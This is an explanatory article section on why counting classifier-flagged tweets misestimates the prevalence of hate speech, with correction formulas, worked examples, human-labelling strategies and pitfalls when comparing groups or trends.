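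The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has taken a middle position. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, see possible benefits such as fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material. They also warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They urge Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. Those results would do more to settle the dispute than further statements from either side.

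The Oversight Board has since begun research on guidance for the whole industry, introduced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that works against online antisemitism, sent the Board an example of coded hate. An AI-generated Instagram video showed Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz with the text "- 6 million" and a juice box emoji, which stands for "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar. A classifier that read only the text would have little chance of recognising this as hate.

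### Why flagged tweets are not a count of hateful ones

A researcher who counts flagged tweets includes the false positives and leaves out the hate that the classifier missed. The resulting error depends on two familiar measures:

flagged tweets / hateful tweets = recall / precision

Davidson and colleagues' 2017 classifier had a recall of 0.61 and a precision of 0.44 for hate, so counting the tweets it flagged would have overestimated the amount of hate in its own corpus by 39%. The overestimate gets much larger when hate is rare. In the earlier example of 100,000 tweets, of which 700 (0.7%) were hateful, the classifier flagged 5,525, nearly eight times the actual number.

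Counting only the posts that a platform has acted on can instead produce an undercount. For the first half of 2024, X reported a violation rate of 0.0123%. Digiday explains that this is the number of posts X removed or labelled, divided by all posts. The rate therefore leaves out violations that X missed or ignored, and it would fall if X stopped enforcing its rules. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of tweets in 2022 were hateful under Twitter's own policy, more than 20 times X's 2024 rate for all violations, although the two years aren't strictly comparable.

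If the researcher knows the classifier's error rates, a formula can correct the flagged share. The flagged share has two parts:

flagged share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

If a classifier flags 5.525% of tweets and has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the true share of hateful tweets is (0.05525 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.7%. This result depends heavily on the false positive rate.

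| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated share of hateful tweets |
|---|---|
| 4.5% | 1.4% |
| 5.0% | 0.7% |
| 5.5% | 0.03% |
| 5.6% | −0.1% |

A mistake of half a percentage point in the false positive rate can double the estimate or reduce it almost to zero, and a slightly larger one gives an impossible negative result. This happens because nearly all the flagged tweets are harmless, so the researcher is subtracting one number from another of almost the same size. Recall matters much less. If it were 0.70 or 0.90 instead of 0.80, the estimate would be 0.8% or 0.6%.

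### Labelling a random sample by hand

Measuring a false positive rate of 5% to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 labelled harmless tweets. Even then, the corrected estimate of the share of tweets that are hateful could be anywhere from 0.03% to 1.4%. A researcher who can label that many tweets would do better to label 7,300 random ones and count the hateful ones. About 51 would be hateful, giving an estimate of 0.7% with a margin of error of 0.2 percentage points.

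The classifier can still help if the researcher labels random samples of flagged and unflagged tweets and weights the results, as in the study of abuse against women journalists and politicians. With 2,300 flagged and 5,000 unflagged tweets, the expected results are:

0.05525 × 10.1% + 0.94475 × 0.15% = 0.56% + 0.14% = 0.7%

| Use of about 7,300 labels | Likely range of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Measure the false positive rate, then apply the formula (recall known exactly) | 0.03% to 1.4% |
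| Label random tweets and count the hateful ones | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| Label random samples of flagged and unflagged tweets | 0.6% to 0.8% |

In the last two methods, a bad classifier can't bias the result, because people's labels determine the share of hate. A better classifier only makes the last method more precise. The sample people label must come from the tweets the researcher wants to describe, so labels from an old corpus can't be used instead.

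Human labelling can also change over time. Meta estimates the prevalence of harmful content from labelled samples, and its figure for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewers' training and workflow. A team can detect such a change by relabelling some old posts under the new instructions and comparing the results. Meta plans to use AI for these measurements in future reports. If similar models both remove posts and measure what remains, the measurement may miss the same hate that moderation missed, so an independent human sample will still be necessary.

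### Comparing groups and periods

A correct total doesn't prove that a classifier works. In a test in *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the open language model Zephyr labelled 43.0% of tweets hateful, exactly the true share. It had missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones, and the two kinds of error happened to cancel out. With the same error rates, Zephyr would label 28% of tweets hateful in a collection where 10% were, and 24% in one where 1% were, greatly understating the difference between the two collections.

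Different error rates can also create an apparent difference where none exists. Suppose 1% of tweets are hateful in each of two communities, and the classifier's recall is 0.80 for both. Its false positive rate is 3% in the first community and 6% in the second, whose members use more reclaimed slurs. The classifier will flag 3.8% of the first community's tweets and 6.7% of the second's, so the second will appear almost twice as hateful. Applying one average correction to both would not remove the difference.

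The same problem affects trends. After an attack on a mosque, many people quote and condemn hateful statements, which might raise the false positive rate from 5% to 6%. If the true share of hateful tweets stayed at 0.7%, the flagged share would rise from 5.5% to 6.5%. A researcher who corrected the new figure with the old false positive rate would get 2.0% and report that hate had nearly tripled, although it had not changed.

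Classification errors can also distort studies of what causes or accompanies abuse. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reports that Perspective identified toxic comments with an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79. An analysis that treated Perspective's labels as correct found a small negative effect of likes on toxicity that did not exist. In another analysis, the errors hid a real relationship. Collecting more comments doesn't remove the bias, and it makes the biased result look more certain.

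A study that compares groups or periods needs a labelled random sample from each. A monthly series might need several hundred tweets labelled each month, divided between flagged and unflagged tweets and labelled under the same guidelines throughout. When a team changes classifiers, as Perspective's users must after its closure, it should score some of the same tweets with both tools. If the old tool is no longer available, the team should treat the results as two separate series.
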